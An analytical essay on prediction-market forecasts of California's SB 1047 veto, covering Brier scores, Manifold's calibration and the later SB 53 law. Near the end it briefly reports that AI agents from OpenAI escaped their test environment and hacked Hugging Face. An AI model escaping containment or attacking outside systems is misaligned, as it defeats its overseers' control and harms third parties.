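Traders began arguing about this in the comments on the main market as soon as the news was out. JBar thought Newsom was trying to please both sides by giving opponents the veto and supporters sympathetic words about serious risks and the promise of a stronger bill. JBar thought Newsom chose his advisers for the same reason, with Li meant to appeal to investors and the industry, Cuéllar to the policy world and Chayes to local academics.

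In the Manifold comments, another trader, WilliamKiely, objected that Newsom was asking for a weaker bill, one that exempted basic uses. The two soon agreed that both were right, since Newsom had called for a law that covered more sizes of model but fewer uses. JBar noted that Newsom had put the complaint about size first, and that the Wall Street Journal's subtitle had also said he wanted "more encompassing rules".

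Few people believed that complaint. Mowshowitz argued that Newsom would have been more likely to veto a bill that covered more models. Twelve days earlier Newsom had worried about a chilling effect on open-source developers, but now he objected that the bill left smaller developers alone. The journalist Kelsey Piper asked whether a single person in California thought this was his real reason, and blamed lobbyists. Aaronson, in *Sad times for AI safety*, called the explanation disingenuous and said nobody on either side had taken it seriously.

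Michael Cohen, another supporter, pointed out that Newsom could have told Wiener at any time that the bill did not go far enough. Wiener told KQED that the governor's office had not engaged with his office while the bill was going through the Legislature. Staying out of the negotiations made more sense if Newsom wanted to keep his options open than if he wanted a broader law.

Pelosi's reaction did not help Newsom. She thanked him by repeating her August comment about small entrepreneurs and academics, although he had just criticized the bill for regulating only the biggest models.

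His preference for rules about uses is easier to believe. He signed 17 bills on particular AI problems that year, according to KQED, and had already issued an order requiring companies seeking state contracts to document how they used generative AI. Ball, who took at least part of the message at face value, worried about such rules and wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* that this kind of paperwork was "no way to run a civilized economy". The message probably combined a real view about what to regulate with an excuse about small models.

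Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, offered a less cynical explanation. He told KQED that many people in Sacramento could not predict what the bill would do to the industry. After so many warnings from companies, they might have decided that a veto was safer. His explanation fits Newsom's remarks at Dreamforce better than the veto message does.

Mowshowitz also checked share prices for signs that the bill had threatened the industry. He saw no substantial movement on 17 September, when the bill's chances fell by 26 percentage points, or on the Monday after the veto. This rules out only a large effect. If the bill would have cut Nvidia's value by 1%, the news from Dreamforce should have raised the share price by about a quarter of one percent, too little to notice on an ordinary day. Concern about supplies of quartz for chipmaking also made Monday's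 prices harder to interpret.

The main market resolved NO that Sunday. Traders who had bought NO at 0.50 early in the month doubled their stake, and those who had bought at 0.74 around 20 September made 35%.

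## After the veto: how good was the forecast?

How good the forecast looks depends on the date chosen, just as traders' profits depended on when they bought. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Because SB 1047 did not become law, each price's score is its square. The two Polymarket prices below come from thezvi.

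| Forecast that the bill would become law | Date in 2024 | Probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, main market | Between 29 August and mid-September | About 50% | 0.25 |
| Polymarket, before Newsom's remarks | 17 September | 46% | 0.21 |
| Polymarket, after his remarks | 17 September | 20% | 0.04 |
| Manifold, main market | About 20 September | 26% | 0.07 |

The 50% price shouldn't count for or against the market, because its Brier score would have been 0.25 whatever Newsom did. If the main market had stayed at 50% from the bill's passage until Dreamforce and at 26% from then until the veto, it would have averaged about 0.18 for the month. Anyone who relied on the 15% base rate for vetoes would have given the bill an 85% chance and scored 0.72. Neel Nanda, who put the chance of a veto at 80% while Manifold's price was near 50%, scored 0.04.

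These numbers depend a lot on luck. Suppose the market's price of 26% on 20 September exactly matched the bill's true chance of becoming law. That price would score 0.07 if the bill failed and 0.55 if it became law, for an expected score of 0.19.

In a well-calibrated market, about 26% of the events priced at 26% happen. One event can't show whether a market is well calibrated. A trader who gave the bill a 26% chance of becoming law gave it a 74% chance of failing, while a trader who gave it a 5% chance of becoming law gave it a 95% chance of failing. Its failure was only 1.3 times as likely on the second view, which is weak evidence for that view. Telling the two apart would take something like 20 comparable bills, of which about five would become law on the first view and about one on the second.

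### Was it free money?

After the veto, Dean Ball wrote that it had been "obvious to everyone paying attention" since Newsom's remarks about a chilling effect, and that "prediction markets were low-iq throughout, maybe not enough trading". Mowshowitz replied on thezvi by asking why, in that case, people had not taken the free money. Manifold's *Calibration* similarly argues that experts who know better than a prediction market's price should be able to profit by trading, and that their trades would correct the price.

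If the veto became obvious only on 17 September, as Ball says, a price near 50% before then was not foolish, and that part of his complaint fails. The rest of his complaint is that traders should afterwards have put the chance of a veto at 95% or more, not 74%.

At Manifold's price of about 20 September, a trader who was certain of a veto could expect a return of 35% in nine days. One who put the chance of a veto at 95% could expect 28%, and one who put it at 80% could expect 8%. On Polymarket, NO cost 80 cents after the remarks, so a trader who was certain of a veto could expect a 25% return in real money. Tying up capital for such a short time was a poor reason not to bet, though it was a better reason in the spring, when a NO bet would have locked up a trader's mana for months.

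A more convincing explanation, at least on Manifold, is that the prize was tiny. Users could turn mana into real money only by donating it to charity. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) describes how Manifold announced in April 2024 that it would cut the value of those donations by 90%. Users had a short time to donate at the old rate, and they plainly cared what their mana was worth. The number of donations to the most popular charity rose more than a hundredfold within a week. At the new rate of a dollar per thousand mana, the largest profit on the SB 1047 market was worth only about $54 to a charity.

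A big bet also worsens its own price. In a pool that would hold 10,000 shares of each kind at 50%, pushing the price from 26% down to 5% costs about Ṁ26,700 and buys about 30,400 NO shares. If the bill dies, the profit is Ṁ3,600, worth $3.60. That is a return of 14%, compared with 35% for a small bet at the starting price. An expert on Sacramento politics could reasonably decide that $3.60 isn't worth the effort.

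Traders could bet real money elsewhere. Manifold announced its sweepcash markets on 18 September, the day after Newsom's remarks, and a unit was worth about a dollar. When Rasooly and Rozzi later experimented on 110 of these markets, they spent an average of about $16 to move a price by four percentage points. Such a price is cheap to correct, but traders have correspondingly little to win by doing so. Polymarket was bigger, and Mowshowitz's question applies more strongly there. But Polymarket did not accept US customers in 2024, which shut out most people who followed the California Legislature closely, unless they got around the block.

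Some people did bet on NO, including Nanda, who held a large NO position when the price was near 50%. Hedging by the bill's supporters can't explain a price that was too high, because their hedging lowers the price toward the figure Ball thought was right.

Wishful thinking may have raised the market's forecast. In an informal survey that Rasooly and Rozzi cite, most Manifold users described themselves as aligned with or interested in the rationalist movement, an online community in which worry about advanced AI is common. Many of them probably wanted Newsom to sign the bill, and some may have overestimated the chance that he would.

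Mowshowitz's argument is therefore a weak defence of Manifold's 26%. It is a better defence of Polymarket's 20%, because traders there could earn more by correcting a bad price, although the people most likely to know still could not easily trade.

### Manifold's record on other questions

The charge of low intelligence "throughout" is easier to test on thousands of questions than on one. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reconstructed the prices of 6,272 randomly chosen Manifold questions about outside events such as elections and technology releases. The final prices averaged 42.8%, and 41.9% of the questions resolved YES. A week before trading closed, the average price was 1.3 points too high, and questions priced at 50% resolved YES about 48% of the time. The 26% price for SB 1047 dates from about nine days before the end, when Manifold's prices have usually been close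 to right on average.

The final prices in this sample had an average Brier score of 0.049, which is too strict a standard for the SB 1047 prices because a final price often comes after the news. For questions created since January 2025, Chen and colleagues report a score of 0.183 one day after opening and 0.062 at the end. Compared with those scores, 0.07 with nine days to go is respectable, though a single score may not mean much. Those questions were created after the cut in the value of mana, so the cut did not ruin the site's accuracy.

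The average error was near zero because two opposite errors offset each other. Questions with low final prices resolved YES less often than the prices implied, and questions with high final prices resolved YES more often. The curve Chen and colleagues fitted to final prices would adjust 26% to about 18%. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found a similar pattern on Polymarket and Kalshi, a US exchange for bets on events, where political prices were often too close to 50%. This is the best evidence for Ball's view. It suggests 26% was several points too high, but even an 18% chance of becoming law would not mean the bill was obviously dead.

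Ball also suggested that there had been too little trading. Rasooly and Rozzi measured how well Manifold's traders correct a bad price. Between December 2023 and April 2024 they took 817 questions and, for each one, randomly chose to buy YES until the price rose by five points, buy NO until it fell by five points, or do nothing. The first two groups started ten points apart. The gap was still about 7.5 points after a week and 5.6 points after 60 days, although the bets were not based on any information.

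Prices recovered faster in busier markets. In markets with more traders than the median, prices moved back 33% of the way within a week of being pushed, compared with 17% in the other half. They moved back 47% of the way when the same question was on Metaculus, compared with 23% when it wasn't, though that difference could be due to chance. The sweepcash version of the SB 1047 market alone had 103 traders, while the questions in the experiment averaged 27, and Metaculus' *Will California Senate Bill 1047* was almost the same question. But even at the 47% rate, about half of a mistaken push on 20 September would have remained a week later. Ball could be right that the price was slow to correct, even though this market was larger than most.

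*Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, a forum post, found that accuracy improved with trading volume up to about Ṁ10,000 and then stopped improving. The mana version of the SB 1047 question was almost certainly past that point, so on that evidence more volume would not have helped. But the finding deserves little weight because the author selected questions using facts nobody could have known when the forecasts were made. After a reader pointed this out, the author decided to withdraw the post.

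Play money is not an obvious handicap. Earlier studies reviewed by Chen and colleagues found that it did about as well as real money on sports but worse on some other events. Rasooly and Rozzi cite a comparison in which Manifold did better than older prediction markets on the 2022 US midterm elections. Hypermind, which runs its own play-money market, reported in July 2026 that it was as accurate as Polymarket and Kalshi, though it has an interest in advertising that result.

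### Share prices as a test of the bill

Mowshowitz took the flat share prices on 17 September and on the Monday after the veto as evidence that SB 1047 was no great threat to the AI industry. A Manifold commenter had thought of the same test on the night of the veto, wondering whether the chipmaker Nvidia would get a noticeable boost the next day.

Mowshowitz put most weight on Nvidia. He conceded on thezvi that a law covering only a few giants might have helped Google and Microsoft, and that Meta's investors might even have welcomed a check on its open models. But any large drop in AI progress would have hurt Nvidia.

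The test for 17 September has a timing problem. Newsom was due to speak at 6 p.m. New York time, two hours after the stock market closed, so any reaction in regular trading should have come on 18 September. That day the Federal Reserve cut interest rates by half a percentage point, which was much bigger news for investors.

Monday was the right day to look, but by then traders gave the bill only about a 20% or 25% chance of becoming law, so the veto could move share prices by only that fraction of the bill's full effect. If the law would have taken 30% off Nvidia's value, the veto should have added about 6%, and people would have noticed. If it would have taken off 5%, the veto should have added about 1%, and that Monday's worry about quartz supplies from Spruce Pine, North Carolina, could easily have hidden that.

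Even 5% of Nvidia's market value would have been an enormous cost for one state law to impose, since a first fine of about $10 million is trivial to companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars or more. The flat prices are therefore evidence against the claim that SB 1047 would have wrecked the industry. But OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies the bill would have affected most directly, had no publicly traded shares. We can learn very little from the prices about what compliance would have cost the labs, or whether small open-source developers would have held back, as Newsom feared.

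### SB 53 and the next market

The working group that Newsom set up after the veto published its report in 2025. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which AI companies disclose how they manage risks and the state can check what they say. In a press release of 9 July 2025, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Senator Scott Wiener announced that he was rebuilding another bill, SB 53, on the group's recommendations. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

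The new law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and protects employees who report serious risks, according to *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025). It also sets up a channel for reporting critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office and lets the attorney general seek civil penalties from companies that do not comply. It revives the plan for a public computing cluster from the early drafts of SB 1047 but leaves out that bill's shutdown duty and yearly outside audits.

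SB 53 could not change the result of the 2024 market, whose rules excluded other bills and later sessions. A separate Manifold question, *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?*, covered it. Manifold's stored copies of the page show a price of 51% with 10 traders on 31 January 2025, and 47% with 12 traders on 8 June. The question resolved YES on 4 October, giving those prices Brier scores of 0.24 and 0.28. Traders therefore did about as well as a coin toss in January and slightly worse in June. The market was very small even by Manifold's standards, with 17 traders by the end and a top profit of Ṁ417, or about 42 cents.

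This time Ball made his own forecast in advance. He told Transformer he was roughly 75% confident that Newsom would sign SB 53 by the end of September (*California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*). That scores 0.06, about the same as Manifold's 26% for SB 1047. He had the advantage of forecasting after the bill had taken shape, and tech companies were fighting it less openly than they had SB 1047.

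SB 53 is still in force. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes it as a first step that California will need to strengthen, and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The state said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Wiener said Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

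*California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that the law also faces pressure from a Justice Department task force targeting California's AI laws. Newsom has meanwhile moved closer to the bill he rejected. On 18 September 2026, he ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations by 16 November on kill switches and mandatory independent verification.
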